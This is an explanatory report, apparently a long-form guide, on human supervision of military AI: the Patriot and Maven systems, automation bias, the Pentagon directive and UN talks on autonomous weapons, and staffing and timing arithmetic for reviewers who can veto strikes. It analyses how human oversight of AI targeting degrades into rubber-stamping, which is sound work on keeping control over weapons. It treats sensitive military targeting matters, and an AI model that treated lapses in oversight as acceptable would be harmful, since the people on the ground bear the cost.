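# Human-on-the-loop oversight of military AI: what it demands of operators and how to make it work

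## What it means to supervise a military AI system from "on the loop"

In human-on-the-loop oversight, a military system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or change what it does. Air-defence crews have worked this way since the 1980s, because incoming missiles leave too little time to carry out every step of an engagement by hand. Engineers now plan the same arrangement for swarms of drones. Staff officers can also end up in it without anyone planning it, when software proposes targets faster than the officers can examine them.

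The "loop" is the cycle from detecting something to acting on it and seeing the result. The person on the loop is the supervisor, whatever their rank or post.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves the action. For example, a remotely piloted drone can circle above a vehicle for hours, but it cannot fire a missile until its crew pulls the trigger.

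A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself and the person can stop or change what it does. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system works this way in its automatic mode. The computer tracks an incoming object, classifies it and launches an interceptor, while the crew watches and can veto the engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the crew decides whether to fire. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an Army Research Laboratory primer for commanders and designers, reports that Patriot units used the automatic mode successfully against Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars, though Patriots also fired on friendly aircraft.

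When humans are out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles, for example, guided themselves to the target by matching the ground below against stored terrain maps, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe in *Beyond Targeting*. Planners had chosen the target, but those versions had no link for redirecting the missile or calling it back, so nobody could correct a mistake in the plan after launch.

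The three differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The drone fires no missile, the Patriot in automatic mode launches its interceptor, and the Tomahawk is unaffected. On a ten-level scale of automation drawn up by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and reproduced by Hawley and colleagues, the line between in and on the loop falls between levels five and six. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, while at level six it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. An operator who is too distracted or overloaded to respond therefore blocks the action at level five but lets it through at level six.

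Official labels do not always show which side of that line a weapon is on. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matched the campaigners' term "human-on-the-loop weapon" to "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" in the US Defense Department's directive on human judgment over force. The directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers weapons with or without a supervisor. The human's position can also change during a mission, as when a Patriot operator switches modes, and it can differ between functions. People chose the Tomahawk's target, for example, but had no part in its flight. Saying that a human is "on the loop" therefore means little without specifying the function and the moment.

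Having a person at the console does not by itself make oversight effective. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, likewise wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

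### From steering to supervising

Engineers call the supervisor's work supervisory control. Sheridan came to the idea through space flight. A signal to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so a controller who tried to steer from the ground would always be reacting to a situation that had passed. Sheridan proposed that the onboard computer handle the moment-to-moment operation while people on the ground set its goals. Air defence came to divide control the same way because, although its signals are quick enough, the threat is too fast for the crew.

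Sheridan listed five functions that stay with the person. Planning means choosing how to reach the goal, for instance which sites an air-defence unit should protect first. Instructing means setting the computer's mode and parameters to carry out the plan. Monitoring means dividing attention among the displays to check that the system is behaving as it should. Intervening means interrupting the system with a new command or taking direct control. Learning means building a mental model of the system good enough to predict its behaviour in situations new to the supervisor.

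Hawley and colleagues describe the five as nested cycles. Monitoring repeats constantly, an intervention usually leads back to new instructions, and what the supervisor learns from one event feeds the plan for the next. A later version of the list, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), adds diagnosing between monitoring and intervening. This helps anyone planning such a post, because working out what has gone wrong takes time that "see it, stop it" leaves out.

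None of these functions involves steering the system, and two of them, planning and instructing, take place before it acts. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) sort on-the-loop supervision by when the person can act. Synchronous supervisors watch constantly and can intervene in real time. Asynchronous supervisors review the system periodically or after it has acted, so they affect only what it does later. Anticipatory supervisors set limits before the system begins to decide. For operations in which failure could cost lives, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich want supervision on the loop, ideally synchronous. Timing matters with weapons because a review the morning after a strike may improve later strikes but comes too late to stop that one. Limits set in advance are still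 useful, and they are the main form of control when events move too fast for anyone to follow.

### Why software that proposes targets belongs here

A decision-support system is software that gathers and ranks information or recommends actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person. On paper, that person is in the loop, but this description can be misleading.

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017 by automatically sorting drone footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how people use it. The system combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations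 in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and a person checks the label. The user can then select a detection and compare the aircraft or other units that could strike it, which the software ranks by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches its effect from the same screen.

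Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also let users question the data in plain language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The language model was originally Anthropic's Claude, but the Pentagon barred Anthropic in 2026 in a dispute over permitted uses and turned to other suppliers. When the model changes, what supervisors know about where the old model tended to go wrong may not apply to the new one.

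*Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every American regional command used Maven by March 2026. Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. They also credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many people worked in parallel, so this average does not show how long any one reviewer had.

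Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Taken literally, this means every reviewer is in the loop. But approval is a check only if the reviewer has time to examine what they are approving. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, studied Maven in 2024 and described the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour (quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*). A commander working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. Not all of the decisions would be strikes, and a staff would share the work, but even twenty people working in parallel would have only 72 seconds per decision.

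At a rate like this, the reviewer stops examining each nomination, scans the stream for ones that look odd, and lets the rest through. The software still waits for a click, but the reviewer now works like a Patriot crew in automatic mode, letting the system run and stopping the exceptions. The reviewer is still in the loop if nominations wait until someone has time to examine them. If someone approves them unexamined, the reviewer has become a supervisor and has the same needs as any other supervisor.

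The time that targeting software saves can go into closer examination, a smaller staff or more targets, and the commander chooses which. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, so there is a serious argument that automating the gathering improves scrutiny by giving people more time to think. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but it supports this with figures on speed and staffing and gives no error rates. The staffing figures suggest that total analysis time fell. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a team of 20 with Maven did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If the older team spent 3 percent of its time on analysis, that was equivalent to 60 people analysing full time, so 20 people who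 did nothing else would supply a third as much analysis for the same output. Both inputs are rough, so this calculation is only an illustration.

Outside observers doubt that operators are properly examining what they approve. Klare, writing after a US strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, cites Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, who feared that approval could become "a mere formality". Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 gave a similar warning, which Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

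### What is hard about the job

Five terms recur in research on people in such posts. Situation awareness is perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. A supervisor who has lost it can still stop the system but no longer knows when to. Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up at a given moment, and too little can be as harmful as too much. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare events the longer one keeps watch. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, whether by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

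These problems have a common root, which *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described in industrial plants and flight decks. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operator only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The machine takes the routine work, and the person handles the rare, hard cases with less practice than before.

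Someone who takes over from an automatic system usually does so because something is wrong, and so needs more skill than usual. But skills fade without use, and an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one after months of watching a screen. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to step in within seconds has no time for this and must rely on what he or she has already noticed.

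Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge calls checking the machine's decisions "an impossible task", because the organisation installed the machine to decide faster, or better, than the operator. The operator cannot verify each decision in real time, and can at most judge whether it looks acceptable.

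Two of her conclusions apply directly to weapons. First, if a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If such a response is impossible and the failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system. Second, the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training, because the job no longer gives operators practice.

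Her paper argues from plant experience and other people's studies, and it has held up well after more than forty years. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of published cases, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable, but its method could not show how widespread they were. Hawley and colleagues applied the argument to air defence almost point by point. They also explain why a person should stay involved. A human adds little to a fully predictable task but can contribute more as the situation becomes more ambiguous, and air battles are often ambiguous.

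Setting up an on-the-loop post begins with listing the decisions the supervisor must be able to make and what they need to know to make each one. From this list, planners can calculate how many cases will arrive, how long each will take, and how many one person can oversee. They then lower that last figure because people tire, lose track of the situation, and trust the machine too much or too little. It makes sense to design the displays and stop controls and train the crew only once the figure is realistic. Finally, planners test the crew and the machine together at the tempo they will face, with errors included for the supervisor to catch.

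## Listing what the supervisor must decide and know

The list of decisions starts from the rules on autonomous weapons, because they define what the supervisor is responsible for. American policy and the United Nations texts call for human judgment over the use of force but do not specify what a person has to know to exercise it, so whoever sets up the supervisor's post must work that out.

### What the rules require

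The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. It defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that lets operators step in and end an engagement, even when the weapon has failed, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The 2023 text was still current in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

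The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. According to a 2018 US government paper, the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, between missions and even between the functions of one weapon. Judgment in this sense covers the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

The directive's other clauses are more concrete. Training must show operators what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and the interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. If its behaviour changes, such as through machine learning, testers must examine it again. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before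 fielding. The directive exempts from both approvals supervised systems that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack by missiles and other equipment.

The directive applies only to weapons, so on its face it does not cover software that only proposes targets, although the officer who approves the proposals may in effect be a supervisor. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is broader and covers decision-support systems. States that endorse this non-binding declaration agree to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias.

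States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because this definition depends on what a system can do, a supervised weapon appears to count if it could have acted alone. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholar Aurel Sari adds that the wording could also cover sensors and analytical software that feed a weapon over a network. Some targeting software might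 then need the same legal review as the weapon.

The report also requires "control and human judgment" over such weapons. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", and the new order matters because "human" now modifies only "judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, reports that Portugal and Pakistan were among those who objected that "control" alone could mean something a machine does without anyone's involvement. The article compares the final report with the June draft and finds that the experts also dropped a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, a limit on the number of engagements a weapon could carry out by itself, and a rule against substantial changes to its targets or mission limits without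 human approval.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft, would have had states "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It listed this among measures to take "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots, in its statement on *Box IV* (2026), asked states to delete that phrase because the campaign wanted the measures to be binding. The draft before the final session still had a provision on automation bias, and a United Nations transcript shows one delegation supporting it there.

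None of this is binding yet. The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus, and opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, was enough to prevent a mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an "instrument", and states will then decide whether to make it binding. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, a critic of the outcome, writes that "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" at about half past three on the last morning, and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped with it.

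### Which duties an evaluator could measure

Some of these duties can be measured. Once someone has defined unacceptable damage, an evaluator can simulate a hundred weapon failures and count how often the supervisor stops the engagement in time. The definition of a supervised weapon does not set a required success rate, and a supervisor who succeeds in 93 runs would meet a 90 percent standard but miss a 95 percent one. The evaluator can also check logs to see whether the weapon kept to its time and area limits, and test whether trained operators understand the interface. To measure automation bias, the evaluator can insert known mistakes into the stream of cases, a technique called seeding errors, and count how many the supervisor accepts.

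Requirements for "appropriate" judgment and mitigation "as much as possible" cannot be tested, because no result would count as a breach. A commander has to replace them with a local standard, for example that the reviewer opens the original imagery for every nomination. Even that standard covers only behaviour, because software can record how long a reviewer had an image open but cannot detect whether the reviewer thought about it.

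Several of the clauses the experts dropped would have been among the easiest to check. Counting engagements requires only a log. In the last session, Russia, India and Israel complained that words such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear, and a delegate from the University of Nottingham replied the next day with definitions. The delegate defined traceability as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone can reconstruct them. An evaluator can test that by trying to replay an engagement from its records. Predictability is harder to check. Türkiye argued that nobody can expect a system that learns to be absolutely predictable, and Pakistan answered that it wanted only a system predictable enough to use. Whoever sets the standard must still decide how predictable that is.

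### The legal judgments as questions

According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations. For now, a supervisor's legal tasks therefore come from the existing law of armed conflict, chiefly the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these principles most fully. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts the core of all three principles.

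Distinction means that attackers may aim at fighters and military objectives but never at civilians or civilian objects. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. The supervisor must therefore know who is using the building now, what they are using it for, and what destroying it today would gain. Under the protocol, an attacker who is in doubt about a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, must presume that it is civilian, so the supervisor must also know how much doubt there is.

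The "now" in that question matters more for some targets than for others. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from objects that are military only through their use. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying commuters by the time the weapon arrives in the afternoon. The status of most nominated buildings also depends on their use.

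Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The supervisor must judge how many civilians will probably be in or near the building at the moment of impact, and whether that is too many for what the strike would achieve. The law gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. Whether an attack was proportionate depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, a point that Israel's delegation pressed in Geneva when it objected to a clause on foreseeing a weapon's effects. A supervisor who may later have to account for the decision needs a record of what was on the screen at the time.

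The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and to warn civilians if circumstances permit. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, which is almost exactly the job of a person on the loop. The supervisor therefore has three more questions to answer: "What else could I check in the time left? Would another weapon or another hour do less harm? Has anything changed since we approved this?"

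In 2025, Pakistan's delegation proposed using "human judgment" for the answers to such questions and "human control" for the ability to act on them, meaning the authority to start an attack, halt one under way, or change its method or target. A supervisor needs both. A supervisor who has a stop button but no current picture of the building can't judge whether to press it. An analyst may spot the children in the yard but can't act on that without a line to the firing unit.

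### From goals to information

Goal-directed task analysis turns such questions into a list of the information a supervisor needs. It starts from what people are trying to achieve rather than from their equipment. Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, developed it in studies of fighter pilots and air traffic controllers.

The analyst first interviews experienced people about their goals. A goal is something like "strike only lawful targets, with as little harm to civilians as possible", rather than a task like "press approve". The analyst then breaks the goal into smaller ones, such as deciding whether a strike on a particular building should go ahead, and lists the decisions each one involves as questions like those above.

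For each decision, the analyst then asks what a person would have to know to make it well, at the three levels of situation awareness. If the question is who is using a warehouse, perceiving means seeing that four lorries stood at the gate in an image from 06:10. Understanding means knowing whether the lorries belong to an army supply unit or to a bakery. Foreseeing means estimating whether they, and the people loading them, will still be there when the weapon lands. If the list covers only perception, the resulting screen will show many facts but won't help the supervisor work out what they mean or what will happen next.

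Finally, the analyst asks other experienced people to correct the draft list and compares it with what the system provides. The list describes what the supervisor needs, whether or not existing sensors or software can supply it, so a buyer can see the gaps before signing the contract.

One weakness of the method is that it relies on experts, and few people have long experience of supervising a new system. Those who do will remember ordinary days better than the rare failures the supervisor is there to catch, so it helps to go through past accidents with them as well as normal missions. The method also produces long lists with no order of priority. A supervisor with thirty seconds cannot read forty items, so somebody has to mark the few that could change the decision.

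### A worked example

In this invented example, the software nominates a warehouse as an ammunition store at 14:00. An aircraft can release a weapon at 14:20, the crew can divert the weapon until 14:30, and it would hit at 14:32. The table briefly lists what the supervisor would need.

| What the supervisor needs to know | In this case | Can the machine supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the building is now | Listed as an ammunition store; lorries at the gate this morning | In part. It can match images and signals to a category, but a person must judge whether the present use is military |
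| Source and date of each piece of evidence | Database entry, four years old; informant's report, nine days; satellite image, eight hours | Yes, if the software keeps the source and date attached to each item |
| Civilians present, now and at impact | Nobody visible in the yard; a clinic next door closes at 15:00 | In part. It can count people in view, but not people under a roof |
| The system's confidence | A score of 0.87 | Yes, as a score. Only testing shows what the score is worth |
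| The system's known weak spots | More errors when trees or awnings hide the roof, as they do here | No. Testers have to supply this |
| Alternatives | A smaller weapon; waiting until the clinic has closed; more observation; no strike | In part. It can rank aircraft and weapons, but the value of waiting depends on the commander's plan |
| Time left | 20 minutes to release, 30 to the last moment for diverting | Yes for the weapon. How long the target will stay is an estimate |
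| How to stop | A "divert" order to the crew, and a safe place for the weapon to land | In part. It can carry the order and confirm receipt, but people must settle who may give it |

The machine is best at keeping time and checking records, and worst at determining what is happening inside the building, which most of the legal judgments depend on. The table has no row for whether the harm would be excessive, because no sensor or database holds the answer. Software can estimate casualties, but a person has to weigh them against the purpose of the strike.

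The supervisor should be especially wary of the score. Suppose testers found that the software was right about 90 percent of buildings overall, but only 70 percent of those with hidden roofs. In fifty nominations of buildings with hidden roofs, the supervisor should expect fifteen mistakes, rather than the five suggested by the overall rate. Nobody can work that out from the 0.87, so the test team has to give its findings to the people on shift, and do so again whenever a supplier changes the model.

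Dates and sources need similar care. An old entry looks the same on a map as a new one, and outdated information is one of the concerns about the strike on the school in Minab. Agreement between sources can also mislead. If the database entry and the informant's report both came from the same person, the supervisor has only one piece of evidence. Software can show this only if it records where each item originally came from.

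Any row marked "no" or "in part" needs a deadline and a named person to fill the gap. For this warehouse, that might be a tester for the weak spots, an intelligence analyst for the lorries, and someone watching a live drone feed for the yard and the clinic. If nobody can supply an item that could change the decision, the supervisor should know before the strike that it is missing, because it is easy to mistake an empty field for good news.

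### Whether live supervision is the right place for control

All this assumes that a person watching at the time is the right one to hold control, and not everyone agrees.

Those who want active, informed involvement at the point of decision can argue that whether a building is a lawful target depends on the circumstances at the time, and that attackers must call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful. Only someone who is watching can notice, for example, that a clinic has stayed open late. The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", and Austria told a preparatory meeting for the review conference that humans "must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems".

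The case for live control has always been for *informed* human involvement, so the common objection that a human's presence proves little weakens it less than it seems to. Küsters and Conradie (2026) make this objection in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, arguing from recent wars that oversight can meet an in-the-loop requirement on paper while incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermine it in practice.

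American policy emphasises decisions made before launch. People can exercise judgment over how, when, where and why to use a weapon through testing, orders and limits on area, duration and type of target. Such limits apply every time and do not depend on an operator staying alert. Armed forces have also long used weapons that nobody can call back, such as artillery shells, without anyone concluding that the gunners had no control. In the 2025 talks the US delegation also objected to the term "human control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It said that the term is new, that the law of armed conflict does not require it and that states interpret it differently, so the experts should spell out the existing rules and the specific measures that help to apply them. Russia takes a looser position. It regards human control as important for compliance but wants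 each state to choose the forms and methods, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The objection about vocabulary is a good one, because "meaningful human control" is no easier to test than "appropriate levels of human judgment" until someone breaks it down into items like those in the table. But specific measures were cut from the final UN report. 한겨레21 reports that the American delegation itself opposed a clause against using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires, saying it repeated another paragraph. The clause was removed, along with the cap on engagements. Control before launch depends on such limits, so people who rely on it have reason to want them written down.

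Another difficulty is that limits set in advance depend on facts that can change before the weapon strikes. An artillery shell lands within a minute or so of firing, which leaves little time for, say, a bus to fill with commuters. A weapon that searches for hours leaves much more time for such changes. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would reduce the problem, because a military radar does not become a civilian object while the weapon is in the air, although civilians could still approach it.

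A more pessimistic school holds that review fails in a crisis, whatever stage the rules assign it to. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, yet crew members reported that it was descending towards them. If trained people misread a correct display under pressure, a veto may add little except someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this role. Bainbridge's conclusion supports the pessimistic view, since she held that when failures unfold within seconds, the response should be automated or the system should not be built.

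This is hard to answer for engagements that last seconds, but it does not apply to every crisis. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, had minutes to judge a satellite warning of five American missiles, and he reported a false alarm. He was right, partly because he distrusted the new warning system and expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Planners can try to give supervisors the same kind of knowledge, both of the system's weaknesses and of the wider situation, so that they can check its output. One good decision shows only that this can work, and testing is needed to find out how often it does.

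The disagreement is easier to resolve one piece of information at a time, because some information goes out of date faster than the rest. The warehouse's construction and the street layout will not change in a week, so analysts can assess them days ahead. The warehouse's use may change within hours, and the number of people nearby within minutes. Each judgment should be made at the latest point when the facts can still change and someone still has time to act on them. For this strike, that means setting limits and completing checks before release, then having a live supervisor watch little besides the yard and the clinic for ten minutes.

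If the supervisor would have only a few seconds to decide, or no link to the weapon at all, the planners have to make the judgment beforehand. They can do that responsibly only for targets and places that will not change in the meantime, which may include a radar on an empty headland but not the warehouse next to the clinic.

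## Calculating how much one supervisor can oversee

Once planners know what a supervisor has to decide, they can work out whether one person has time to decide it. They compare the time available to stop an action with the time a person needs, calculate how many reviewers a stream of cases requires, and estimate how many machines one person can supervise. The arithmetic is simple, but it can make a workload look manageable when it isn't, usually because it uses averages, while failures happen when responses are slow or many cases arrive at once. The inputs below are illustrative unless a source is named.

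### Time to stop one action

The intervention window is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the point after which nobody can stop the action. In air defence, distance and speed set its upper limit:

window = (distance at detection − distance at the last useful shot) ÷ speed

Suppose a ship's radar detects an object 15 km away, closing at 300 metres per second, and the last useful moment to fire is when it is 1.5 km away. The object covers the 13.5 km between those points in 45 seconds.

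The supervisor needs time to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the delay on the data link. If it takes 8 seconds to notice the object, 15 to work out whether it is a missile or an airliner, 8 to decide and 3 to press the veto, and the link adds 2, the total is 36 seconds, which seems to leave the supervisor 9 seconds to spare.

The supervisor can easily lose that margin if the system fires early. If it launches its interceptor ten seconds after detection, the supervisor has ten seconds to veto the launch, not 45. A longer delay gives the supervisor more time but leaves less for a second shot if the first misses, so commanders have to weigh both risks when they set it.

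The 36 seconds is also an average. If individual times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 seconds, the supervisor will be too late in about 23 percent of attempts. The 8 seconds for noticing are enough only if the supervisor is looking at the right display. Someone who checks ten displays in turn, for six seconds each, can miss a change for 54 seconds, which is longer than the whole window. If two objects appear together and the supervisor handles them one after the other, the time needed rises to 72 seconds.

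At 600 metres per second the window shrinks to 22.5 seconds, too short for the supervisor to examine even one object. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion essay on the war in Ukraine, describes how Ukraine handles such cases by letting its Octopus drone destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, because waiting for approvals during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

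Slower strikes have the same problem over a longer period. In the warehouse example, the crew can divert the weapon until 14:30, two minutes before it hits. Suppose patients from the clinic start walking across the yard. An analyst watching the drone feed takes 20 seconds to notice them and 30 to report it, the supervisor takes 70 to look and decide, and the crew needs another 50 to receive the order and turn the weapon. The whole process takes 2 minutes 50 seconds, so the supervisor can't react in time to save anyone who enters the yard after 14:27:10, nearly five minutes before impact.

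Technical faults can delay an operator far more than thinking does. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a case from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested robot swarms in mock towns. One windy afternoon in November 2021, a commander launched a swarm at 13:31, and some of the older drones began falling out of the sky almost at once. Colleagues urged the commander to recall them, but the control display was not receiving the drones' positions, and the commander could not send orders until that was fixed. The recall began at 13:37, about six minutes after launch, although nobody had been slow to notice the problem or decide what to do.

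Faster systems also remove delays that used to work as safeguards. Army Times reports that in the first exercise with what became the Maven Smart System, in late 2020, passing one target from a satellite image to a missile unit took 743 minutes. By 2024 it took less than a minute. Most of those twelve hours were wasted, but they gave anyone who doubted the target time to object. When a hand-off takes a minute, people have that time only if planners deliberately add it.

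### Staffing a stream of cases

The average number of reviewers busy at once equals the number of cases arriving per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. According to CSIS, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A thousand cases in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. If each needs a 20-minute check, about 14 reviewers would have to work without a break.

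Nobody can work like that for long, and a team with no slack cannot handle a surge in cases. Planners therefore aim for a lower utilisation, which is the fraction of time on duty that a reviewer spends on cases. At 80 percent utilisation, the same stream needs 18 reviewers on duty at any moment. Covering that around the clock takes 36 people working 12-hour shifts with no days off, or about 76 people working 40 hours a week.

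Counting strikes also understates the work, because reviewers examine the targets they reject too. If they reject half, a day with 1,000 strikes involves 2,000 cases and requires 35 reviewers on duty. But analysts can check fixed targets such as air bases weeks before a war, which leaves fewer cases to review once it starts.

When more cases arrive each day and the staff does not grow, reviewers have less time for each case. GZERO Media (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. Eighteen reviewers at 80 percent utilisation would have 20 minutes for each case at the lower rate and about 4 at the higher one. Manson warns that the ability to verify targets is eroding.

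The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how long each review takes. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software, which analyses video from drones and other cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, or about 71 an hour around the clock. At 80 percent utilisation, that would require three people on duty if each review took two minutes, and thirty if each took 20 minutes. The essay does not report how long a review takes, and its figures on volume come from officials rather than from crews timing their own work.

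Many frontline units reportedly have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised troops. With the same shortage, a review cell planned for 18 reviewers might have only ten. Ten people doing 20-minute checks can clear 30 cases an hour. If 42 cases arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 12 an hour until someone shortens the checks.

### Why enough staff can still be too slow

A team can have enough people for the average load and still clear most cases late. The simplest model of this is a single reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, and review times vary at random too, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The mean time from a case's arrival to its clearance is then

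T = s ÷ (1 − u)

where s is the mean review time and u is utilisation.

The formula comes from counting the cases ahead of a new arrival. If each case stays in the system for a time T, the average number already there is the arrival rate multiplied by T. Each of those takes s to clear, and the arrival rate multiplied by s is the utilisation u, so the new case waits uT. Adding its own review time s gives T = s + uT, which rearranges to the formula above.

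The table uses two-minute reviews and an intervention window of five minutes.

| Utilisation | Cases per hour | Mean time to clearance | Cleared after the window has closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | Very few | 2 minutes | 8% |
| 50% | 15 | 4 minutes | 29% |
| 80% | 24 | 10 minutes | 61% |
| 90% | 27 | 20 minutes | 78% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 40 minutes | 88% |

Raising the load only slightly, from 24 to 27 cases an hour, doubles the delay. Even at 50 percent utilisation, when the reviewer is idle half the time, more than a quarter of cases miss the five-minute window. An almost idle reviewer still misses it in 8 percent of cases, because some reviews take more than five minutes even when no other cases are waiting. More staff won't fix that, but a longer window or simpler cases might.

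A late review means a missed opportunity if the system waits for approval, but if the system goes ahead unless someone stops it, the last column is the share of actions that take place before anyone has finished checking them. The 80 percent that suits an office of analysts may therefore be far too high for a supervisor with a veto.

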